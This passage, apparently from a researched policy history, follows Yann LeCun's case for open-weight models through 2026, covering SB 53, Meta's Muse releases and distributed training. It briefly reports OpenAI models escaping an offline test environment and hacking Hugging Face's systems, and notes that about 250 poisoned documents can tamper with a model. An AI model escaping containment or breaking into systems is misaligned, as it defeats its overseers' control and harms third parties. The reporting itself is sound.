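On 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a language model that anyone could download. The release gave LeCun a new example of what open models could do. Goldman (2025) reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that R1 rivalled leading closed models such as OpenAI's o1, and that DeepSeek claimed to have built it for far less money and with far fewer Nvidia chips. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek's Open-Source LLM Gets High Praise in Silicon Valley*.

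LeCun wrote that DeepSeek's success showed that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", not that China was overtaking the United States. Kellogg (2025) copied the post in *Bluesky Thread* on 24 January. LeCun said that DeepSeek had benefited from open research, including Meta's Llama and PyTorch, a set of tools that Meta had published for building neural networks. DeepSeek had added new ideas and published its own work, he said, so everyone could now benefit from that too. When investors sold technology shares over the news, he called the sell-off a "major misunderstanding", as Capacity Media's *Meta’s AI chief* reported.

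R1 was both Chinese and open, so its success alone could not show whether its origin or its openness mattered more. Later evidence gives each reading some support. In November 2025 an update to the International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the industry's leaders, with the gap closing, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. In 2026 LeCun complained that the West no longer had a credible provider of open platforms. "They're all Chinese," he said, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

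That complaint also bears on the fight over SB 1047. Ion Stoica had predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed it, but by LeCun's account Chinese developers took the lead anyway, so the bill was not what held American open models back.

Critics could also use LeCun's post to argue that, if Llama had helped DeepSeek, an American company had given technology to a rival of the United States. He did not answer that objection at length until July, in Geneva.

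### Davos and the Paris declaration

In the week of R1's release, LeCun told the news agency AFP at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Europe was too afraid of risk. He said that fear among lawmakers led to regulations that were sometimes "premature on risks that, in fact, do not exist", and that this killed innovation. The News International's *Meta guru urges Europe to gamble more on AI*, which carried the interview, noted that he did not mention a specific regulation. He thought Europe had plenty of talent and cited the first Llama, which he said 12 or 13 people in Paris had developed.

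He was less reassuring in a debate at the same meeting, where he called language models intrinsically unsafe because nobody can fully control them, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025). The two remarks are compatible only if such models are too weak to do serious damage, which was the first premise of his argument in 2023.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology law at Oxford, told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that she often asks people to list the laws that stand in the way of progress, and that in many areas no such laws exist. This is a fair challenge to what LeCun said in his interview, though Europe did have an AI Act by then. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were still six months away, so they could have discouraged investment only because people expected them. Wachter was also worried by the EU's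 recent decision to drop a proposed directive on AI liability. LeCun wants the law to regulate how AI is used, and that approach requires victims to have a practical way to sue the companies that use it.

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the meeting at Bletchley Park. France and India co-chaired it, and participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed the declaration on the day. A later count in Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain declined to sign.

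The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical, and warned against market concentration. They also stressed "reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem" (quoted in Business Standard, 2025). Several dozen governments were now agreeing with LeCun, who had been saying for two years that a few companies must not control AI.

The signatories did not adopt LeCun's conclusion. The EU signed the declaration although its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, open or closed. A government could therefore endorse openness in Paris and still regulate models at home. The two refusals to sign are also poor evidence about attitudes to open models, because the declaration covered much else, including energy use and the global governance of AI.

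### The interview in Geneva

On 8 July LeCun appeared by video at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, where Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed him. Thompson said the original plan had been a debate with Geoffrey Hinton. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) is the fullest record of how LeCun defended open models at the time. Thompson pressed him on several weak points in that defence.

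One was national security. Thompson observed that DeepSeek's use of Llama was not what American security officials had been looking for. LeCun replied that closing off Western research might keep ideas from rivals for a time, but the ideas would "seep anyway", and the West would slow itself down in the meantime, which would be "a bit like shooting yourself in the foot". Meta had in turn learned a few tricks from DeepSeek and from Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba. LeCun thought that even if China were completely cut off from foreign research, it would not be far behind, because its scientists and engineers were good. In his view, success depended on how fast a country could turn shared ideas into products, and he considered Silicon Valley more efficient at this than China.

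Observer printed a tidier version of LeCun's answer, in which he also warned of losing the benefits of a "global innovation flywheel". That phrase is not in Digital Watch's transcript, though it fits what he said.

Thompson saw a contradiction. If LeCun wanted the West to lead, it would surely be better if China could not simply download Llama. LeCun can escape the contradiction if secrecy slows the West more than it slows its rivals, but that is a demanding condition. Suppose that a rival can only copy. Its distance behind the leader is then

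lead = v × d

where v is the leader's speed and d the delay before the rival can copy each advance. If openness lets the rival copy after 2 months and secrecy after 12, secrecy produces the larger lead unless it cuts the leader's speed by more than five-sixths. LeCun did not suggest a loss of that size.

His argument is stronger if the rival also makes its own discoveries. If, for example, the rival advances at 90 per cent of the speed an open West would reach, while secrecy holds the West to 80 per cent, the rival gains a little over a month's worth of progress every year and eventually overtakes the West. LeCun gave good reasons to believe that China can do original research. But he did not estimate how much secrecy would slow the West, and whether China would overtake it depends on that number.

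He also treated ideas and weights as if they spread the same way. A competitor who learns of a new training method still has to buy computers and train a model, whereas one who downloads weights gets a model that is already trained. Closed weights can be stolen, or leaked as the first LLaMA's were, but researchers can't pass them on in conversation as they can ideas. Neither man specified whether DeepSeek had benefited from Llama's weights or only from Meta's published methods. If it was only the methods, keeping the weights private would have made little difference.

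A delay can also be valuable even if it does nothing for the West's lead, because it gives governments more time to prepare, which the NTIA calls a policymaking runway. LeCun concedes in his answer that restrictions provide such time. A few months may hardly matter to the economic and political rivals he was discussing, but they could matter a great deal to a hospital that needs to repair its software.

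#### Choosing an assistant's biases

LeCun repeated his 2023 warning about AI assistants that stand between people and everything they read, and called this the biggest danger, at least in the short term. In Geneva he emphasized bias more. He argued that people should be able to choose among assistants with different languages, cultural values and political leanings, for the same reason that a democracy needs a diverse press. He also said that many governments would not accept assistants supplied by a handful of companies in California or China.

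Open weights do make this easier. A newspaper in Senegal can fine-tune a published model on Wolof texts without asking permission, while a closed supplier might never see a reason to do the work. But the organisation that adapts the model usually chooses for its readers, who get whatever it offers. A government that controls the assistants in its country could adapt an open model to praise the government, as easily as a newspaper could adapt one to criticise it. So even if the world has many different assistants, people in any one place may not be able to choose among them.

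LeCun also expected the number of base models to stay small. He compared the future market to the one for operating systems, where Linux runs most of the world's computers, and predicted one or two dominant open platforms and a few proprietary ones. Assistants built on the same base model can differ in tone and opinion but may share mistakes and assumptions from its training data that fine-tuning does not remove.

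#### Safety without a regulator for chatbots

When asked whether two years of experience had shown that open models are safer, LeCun pointed to the record of open-source software and to academic studies of AI safety that required access to the weights. The studies show that researchers can learn more about an open model, which is a real benefit, but they do not show that open models do less harm.

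LeCun compared the chance of a dangerous AI system with the chance that the next jetliner a passenger boards will blow up, which he said decades of careful engineering had made very small. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun answered with the examples he had used in 2023, medical software and driver assistance, which must pass tests before they go on sale. He said chatbots face no such requirement because the risk of major harm from them is small. He added that language models had become more powerful, "but not by huge amounts".

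Aviation does not fit his distinction very well. Regulators certify jet engines as well as the aircraft that carry them, so they inspect a general component before an airline decides where to fly, which is closer to a rule at the model layer. His estimate of progress was also open to dispute. In a January note to the first International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

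LeCun proposed designing more capable future systems so that they can pursue only the objective they have been given, within guardrails that their builders have fixed. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to specify those objectives and guardrails. He did not discuss in Geneva the further problem that, if developers publish such a system, someone who has the weights and the code can write a new objective or delete a guardrail.

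The interview helps answer a question unresolved from 2024, whether LeCun shaped Meta's policy or followed it. He said that nobody reported to him and that he did not build products, but that he had some say in long-term strategy and had vocally advocated inside the company for releasing Llama, though he was not the only one. This is his own account, but he claims little credit, which makes it easier to believe.

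### One model trained in many countries

LeCun ended the interview by proposing that countries unwilling to hand over their data train a common model together. He thought future models would become a repository of all human knowledge and culture, and that much of the material for them was in these countries. Each would supply computing power and keep its data at home, exchanging only "parameter vectors", the lists of numbers that make up a model. He later developed this into a project called Tapestry.

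Researchers at Google DeepMind had already devised a method that could work, called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). In ordinary training, chips must update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. DiLoCo lets groups of machines work for long stretches without contacting other groups. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes the procedure, which for a group of k countries would run as follows.

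1. Every country starts with the same model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Country i trains its copy for H steps on its own data and ends with parameters θᵢ.
3. It sends the others only the change, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
4. The group averages the changes and uses the average to update the common model. In the simplest version,

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

5. Every country receives the new model and begins again.

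A single parameter might start at 0.50. Training in three countries moves it to 0.56, 0.53 and 0.47, changes of +0.06, +0.03 and −0.03. The average change is +0.02, so all three countries continue training from 0.52.

The countries send much less data if each trains alone for longer between exchanges. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, and a set of changes of the same size takes about 11 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the countries exchange changes after every step, their machines stand idle 98 per cent of the time. If they exchange changes every 500 steps, sending takes up only about 11 per cent of the time. The step time is assumed, but the saving is realistic, since *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reports reductions in communication of up to 500 times.

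The largest models in those demonstrations had about 10 billion parameters, one-fortieth of the size in the example. Companies have trained frontier models across several data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), but a company controls its own sites and can connect them as it likes. DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold a full copy of the model, according to IBTimes UK's *From Centralised Data Centers to Decentralised AI Training*. For a frontier model, that would exclude most poor countries unless they pooled their machines or the group split the model among its members, and splitting it would bring back some of the traffic.

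National archives would also be a harder test than the published experiments. In those that matched ordinary training, up to eight copies of a model learned from C4, a standard collection of web pages. Countries would bring different languages and subjects, and their changes might pull the common model in different directions. The countries would then have to decide how much weight to give each one's changes, which engineers cannot settle for them. A plain average gives Iceland the same influence as India, while an average weighted by amount of data favours whoever has digitised the most.

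Even if a country keeps its data at home, a published model could reveal parts of a confidential archive, because language models memorise some of the passages they train on. The other countries also could not check what a member had trained on. AAP reported that attackers may need as few as 250 malicious documents to tamper with a model through its training data. A hostile member could slip that many into a national library unseen.

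Companies can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how firms such as Microsoft and Google could split a 10-gigawatt training run among ten large sites, because it is difficult to find that much electricity in one place. Distributed training therefore makes an international model more feasible, but it may not help that model catch up with the companies LeCun hoped it would balance.

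### What the first safety report found about open weights

LeCun's claims in 2025 can be compared with the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a broad review of the evidence from the start of that year. Governments had agreed at Bletchley Park to support this scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-six experts produced it, with Bengio as chair, and it recommended no specific policies.

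The experts agreed with LeCun on several points. They wrote that open-weight models strongly benefit transparency and competition, and give smaller developers technology they could not afford to create. They cited an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 had an economic impact of €65 billion to €95 billion, and thought that open-weight models released under an open-source licence might have a similar effect. However, the estimate was for ordinary software, and Llama did not have an open-source licence.

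They were less sure that open weights spread power among the leading companies. Competition would probably increase among firms that build applications, but the effect on firms that develop the underlying models was uncertain. They thought a company that publishes a popular model could get many of the benefits Mark Zuckerberg had told investors to expect from Llama, including free improvements and easier recruitment. LeCun's comparison with Linux makes this uncertainty more important, because it suggests that one or two open platforms could dominate, and much would then depend on who runs them.

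Bengio and his co-authors also described the controls that openness makes impossible. They repeated that nobody can recall a published model, and added that even Llama 3.1 405B fits on a USB stick. Governments cannot restrict the fine-tuning of open language models. They also cannot enforce a rule that these models watermark their text, because users can remove the watermark. Methods that make a model perform badly after someone tampers with it were still immature and made it less useful for ordinary tasks.

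The experts added that closed models can leak, and that precautions designed for open release would also help if they did. Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta published it. Most research had not measured the marginal risk of open models, so the experts advised policymakers to look for that evidence and weigh it against the benefits case by case. This advice is consistent with LeCun's view that the models of 2025 were safe to publish, but it does not support a general rule that governments should never restrict a release, because the experts expected the risks to rise or fall as models and defences improved.

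### Meta and the EU's code of practice

Ten days after the Geneva interview, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta could not rely on the Act's partial exemption for open models, which excludes the most capable ones.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reported that his two main reasons were that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them. LeCun and Meta had both made that last argument against SB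 1047.

Neither Kroet nor Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Kaplan naming a measure that went too far, so his second reason is hard to check. His first reason could be sensible, even though companies that sign can expect more legal certainty, according to Kroet. If Meta believed that the code demanded more than the law, it might prefer to comply with the law in its own way and accept some doubt about whether officials would agree.

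Meta's objection had also changed since the previous summer. Rob Sherman had complained to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would make developers meet standards that did not exist. The EU then provided detailed guidance, and Meta rejected it as excessive. A company can consistently object to both a vague rule and a badly written precise one, but after rejecting both it should tell regulators what rule it would accept.

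Unlike Meta, OpenAI said it would sign the code. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that OpenAI saw it as a workable way to meet European rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought his company would probably sign too, according to the Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Both companies mainly sell access to closed models, so their willingness to sign does not prove that a developer that publishes weights could easily follow the code.

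The European Commission had already declined a request from Mistral and other European companies to postpone the Act for two years. On the day of Kaplan's announcement, it published further guidance on complying with the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules took effect on schedule two weeks later, and Kroet reported that companies that had not signed the code could expect more inspections.

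## July 2025 to autumn 2026: Meta changes course, LeCun leaves and California passes another law

On 30 July 2025, twelve days after Meta refused to sign the European code, Mark Zuckerberg began to back away from the policy LeCun had just defended in Geneva. He wrote in Meta's statement *Personal Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than today's would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases.

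The sentence did not commit Meta to anything, and any developer of powerful models could have written it. But Meta had already held back its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April, only previewing it while publishing two others. Zuckerberg was also saying that some models might be too dangerous to publish, a reason LeCun had treated as an excuse when Meta's competitors gave it.

### LeCun leaves Meta

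Meta reorganised its AI work in the same months. LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but now reported to Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had brought in from the data company Scale AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). The article, published on 11 November, cited a Financial Times report that LeCun was leaving to start a company.

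LeCun confirmed on Facebook on 19 November that he would leave Meta after 12 years to continue the research on "Advanced Machine Intelligence" that he and colleagues had pursued for several years (Channels TV, 2025). He stayed until the end of the year. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* added that Meta would be a partner of the new company.

The company is AMI Labs, named after the research programme. It aims to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves, keep a lasting memory and plan. By 19 December LeCun was in talks with investors over a deal that would value the company at about $3.5 billion before its launch, according to Smith (2025). Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun told a Paris conference in July 2026 that he had left Meta because he believed large language models were a dead end. He had held this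 scientific objection since at least 2023, when he told the Senate that language models cannot plan.

None of these reasons is about open weights, so it would be a mistake to present his departure as a protest against Meta's new caution. Working under Wang may have made it easier to leave. Still, the departure helps show how far he had been speaking for his employer. From January 2026 he had no job at Meta to protect, and Meta soon stopped doing what he recommended, yet his argument did not change. In November 2026 he was still accusing Dario Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that open models would become illegal, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He is not fully independent of Meta, since its partnership with AMI Labs gives AMI Labs a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

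### Meta sells its best model and gives away the one before

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. The model ran the assistant in Meta's app and website, and the company planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. Meta offered API access only to selected partners, in a "private preview". Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which anyone could buy access to. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

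Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger, closed Muse Spark. Glimmer came under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". The new licence drops the clause about companies with more than 700 million users, which had kept the Llama models from counting as open source. Glimmer still does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition unless Meta also describes the training data and publishes the training code.

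On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that he had promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model Meta offered. She suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

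Meta kept the promise on 15 October, but by then Muse Spark was no longer its best model. Three days earlier it had launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called its most capable. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg.

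Meta also has a commercial reason not to publish its weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg could tell investors that publishing Llama cost Meta almost no sales. Now Meta charges $4 per million tokens customers send to Muse Wonder and $20 per million it returns, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights, other companies could offer the model for less.

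The October release was nevertheless large. Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised version, has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 816 gigabytes, so the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A government therefore could not control its use by regulating commercial data centres.

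Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reported that the company gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and tested it against its own framework for the most severe risks. SB 1047 would have required a roughly similar procedure, but Meta could choose its own standard for passing, and nobody could have held it accountable for setting that standard too low. A downloader can undo the extra training, so the tests that matter are those run on a copy without it.

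This time Meta used its own licence instead of Apache 2.0. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others may not. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a licence probably disqualifies Muse Spark Open from the AI Act's exemption for open models, whereas Glimmer has a good claim to it.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

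While Meta was changing its policy, California passed the law Newsom had said the state might need. After his veto, he asked a group of experts, with Fei-Fei Li among its leaders, how to regulate the largest models. They recommended "trust but verify", according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, meaning that companies should disclose their safety practices and the state should be able to check them. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026.

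| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations, including later training by the developer |
| Developers | All who train such models | Most duties only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
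| Safety plan | Required, with tests for critical harm | Required; the company must publish it and follow it |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against unreasonable risks | None |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
| Other people's modifications | Developer must guard against harm from derivatives | No such duty |
| Full shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
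| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Computing clusters | Operators must identify large customers | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Penalty | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training, then 30 per cent; damages too | Up to $1 million for each violation |

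The drafters kept the disclosure requirements and dropped nearly everything that could have made a developer liable for harm. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), the journalist Jason Winshell reported that the bill had lost its safety and liability provisions, and he attributed its weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), he reported that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers the law protects.

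Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty for breaking the promises in its own safety plan, as La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* noted, or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. SB 1047 was meant to prevent this by judging every developer against what a reasonable one would do.

In the earlier power-grid example, an attacker used a tuner's version of a builder's open-weight model to do $600 million of damage. Under SB 1047, a careless builder would have risked a penalty of up to $15 million and a claim by the state for damages. Under SB 53, the attack would count as a catastrophe only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, because the damage is below $1 billion. The state could penalise the builder only for faults such as ignoring its own plan or misleading the public, at up to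 $1 million for each. SB 53 would not require the builder to guard against the tuner's changes.

SB 53 is less clear about developers who fine-tune an existing model. It counts the original training run together with the fine-tuning, so someone who modifies a very large model might also count as a frontier developer. Even then, a small company would have only the lighter duties, mainly publishing a basic report on the model and reporting serious incidents. The revenue threshold also largely answers Yacine Jernite's earlier objection on behalf of charities and public laboratories.

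However, LeCun lost on the principle that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than models. SB 53 regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, regardless of how customers use them. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size and ignoring how people use a model, but he then signed a law that does both. The difference in burden between the two bills probably mattered more to him than the objection he shared with LeCun.

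### Meta's response and its political committees

Meta had sent Wiener five pages of complaints about SB 1047. When Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesman called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 three weeks earlier, on 8 September. It would have preferred a federal law, and it wanted California to require more detail about safety tests in future.

LeCun does not seem to have campaigned against SB 53 as he had against SB 1047, but he had not changed his mind about the people who wanted such laws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model in a spying operation, and Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy on X that he was being used by people who wanted regulatory capture and were spreading fear with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. SB 53 had been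 law for six weeks by then and did not restrict publishing weights.

Meta prepared to fight state regulation through elections. In August 2025 it set up a political committee in California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, to back candidates for state office who favoured lighter rules on AI. In September it added a national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to do the same in other states. Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars. This is consistent with its favourable comments on SB 53, since a company can accept one mild law and still want to prevent stricter ones. But it is harder to describe opposition to such laws as a defence of small developers against large ones when no start-up that depends on free models could spend money on that scale.

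The committees did not stop other states from following California. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents from 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

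### The first serious incident under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI models meant to stay in an offline test environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called the narrowing of the law a mistake. The attack probably fell outside the law because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of a critical harm.

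California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the company had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

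No court has yet accepted Bonta's theory. If one does, developers will face state penalties for careless testing under laws far older and vaguer than SB 1047, which at least listed the precautions a company had to take. The suit gives some support to Wiener's 2024 argument that his bill added little to developers' existing liability. OpenAI's models were also closed, so the case shows that a developer can lose control of a model even when its weights are private.

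After the attack, California moved back towards some of what it had dropped. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for registering and accrediting AI auditors. Developers do not have to hire one, but an audit can reduce their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later he issued an order that raised the possibility of placing independent inspectors inside the leading companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". On 18 November the state published recommendations for new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will matter for AI policy well beyond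 the state.

### What this does to LeCun's forecast

SB 53 is a weak test of LeCun's forecast that SB 1047 would essentially kill open-source AI. The forecast depended on developers being unwilling to risk liability for what others did with their models, and SB 53 left out the SB 1047 provisions that would have increased that risk. Meta released Muse Spark Open more than nine months after SB 53 took effect, which is evidence against the view that any regulation of models will end open releases, but it doesn't show how Meta would have acted under a law that might have made it pay damages.

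The release might not even have come under SB 1047. Only 42 billion of the model's 816 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the estimate of training compute should use the active ones. To reach 10^26 operations, Meta would have needed about

10^26 / (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^14 tokens

That is 400 trillion tokens, about 25 times as many as it used for Llama 3.1. Later stages of training add to the total, and companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Unless those stages took far more computing than the first, the strongest American open-weight model of October 2026 was below a threshold that LeCun had expected to put an end to such models. He could not have known in 2024 how far designs of this kind would spread, but his forecast depended on open models continuing to grow until they passed the threshold.

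Meta's retreat from open weights is more informative. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no other American law put comparable liability on developers, and Meta closed its best models anyway. The bill's defeat was therefore not enough to protect open releases. LeCun could still be right that the bill would have discouraged them, even if other things did too. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047 and Meta had then launched Muse Spark without its weights, many people would have mistaken that for proof that he was right.

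Safety and performance, the reasons Zuckerberg and Wang gave, together with the new business of selling access, are enough to explain Meta's change of course. European law may also have played a part, since the AI Act's duties for new models began around the same time, in August 2025. But the Act's strictest duties also apply to closed models, so Meta could not have avoided them by keeping its weights private.

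LeCun's prediction about start-ups has not held up well either. Meta published no major new language model in the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, which is roughly what he had feared the bill would cause. Yet the Los Angeles Times cited an estimate that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026. That total is weak evidence of how small companies fare, because OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of it, but it is hard to reconcile with start-ups dying for lack of American open models, which many could replace with Chinese ones.

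### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese companies led in open-weight models by 2026. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable open-weight model from the United States. TechCentral.ie described Mistral's new trillion-parameter Large 4 as a challenge to Chinese dominance. Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and asked the US government to remove the hurdles facing American ones. In Nolan's report, the disadvantage he mentioned was access to training data, not a safety law.

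Epoch AI, which has the best general measure of the lag, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In late 2024 it had put the lag at about a year, using a different set of tests. The 2026 estimate averages many abilities, so the lag in a particular one, such as hacking, may be longer or shorter.

Closed models have improved quickly since May. In October Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 58, and Muse Wonder Full followed with 56, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That seven-point rise immediately widens the gap in scores between closed and open models,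 but the lag in months depends on how soon an open model reaches 65.

A four-month lag supports LeCun's argument that a few companies need not control AI, because anyone who can wait that long gets a comparable model to keep. It also gives officials little time to prepare for a dangerous ability, a period the NTIA calls a "policymaking runway". California took a year after the veto of SB 1047 to pass a much weaker law.

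## June to December 2026: LeCun against limits on access to powerful models

By June 2026, LeCun had left Meta almost six months earlier, and governments had begun to decide who could use a model as well as who could publish one. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported that the US government had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, the ban included Anthropic employees who were not American citizens.

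LeCun attacked the ban within days at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reported that he compared it to banning the printing press and summed up his view as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He also objected to Anthropic's own decision to let only a small circle of large firms use its cybersecurity systems. The Italian news agency Adnkronos reported that he considered it arrogant to think that only a few people are fit to control AI. He had accused the leading companies of the same "superiority complex" in 2023.

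LeCun's criticism fits the government's limit much better than Anthropic's. The government restricted access by citizenship, which is a poor guide to what people will do with a model. Its ban shut out a hospital in Lyon, while an American criminal could still subscribe. Anthropic chose customers by what they could protect. A large software company that gets a strong model early can find and repair flaws in its products before attackers look for them. Xataka reported that companies with early access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released to a few customers in April, used it to find vulnerabilities. A small company that Anthropic left out still had reason to complain.

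### The printing press and the pen

At VivaTech, LeCun told the journalist Steven Levy that language models spread existing knowledge rather than produce more, and he compared them to the printing press on that basis. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted the press, but that it still brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He dismissed the worst security fears, saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had dealt with them.

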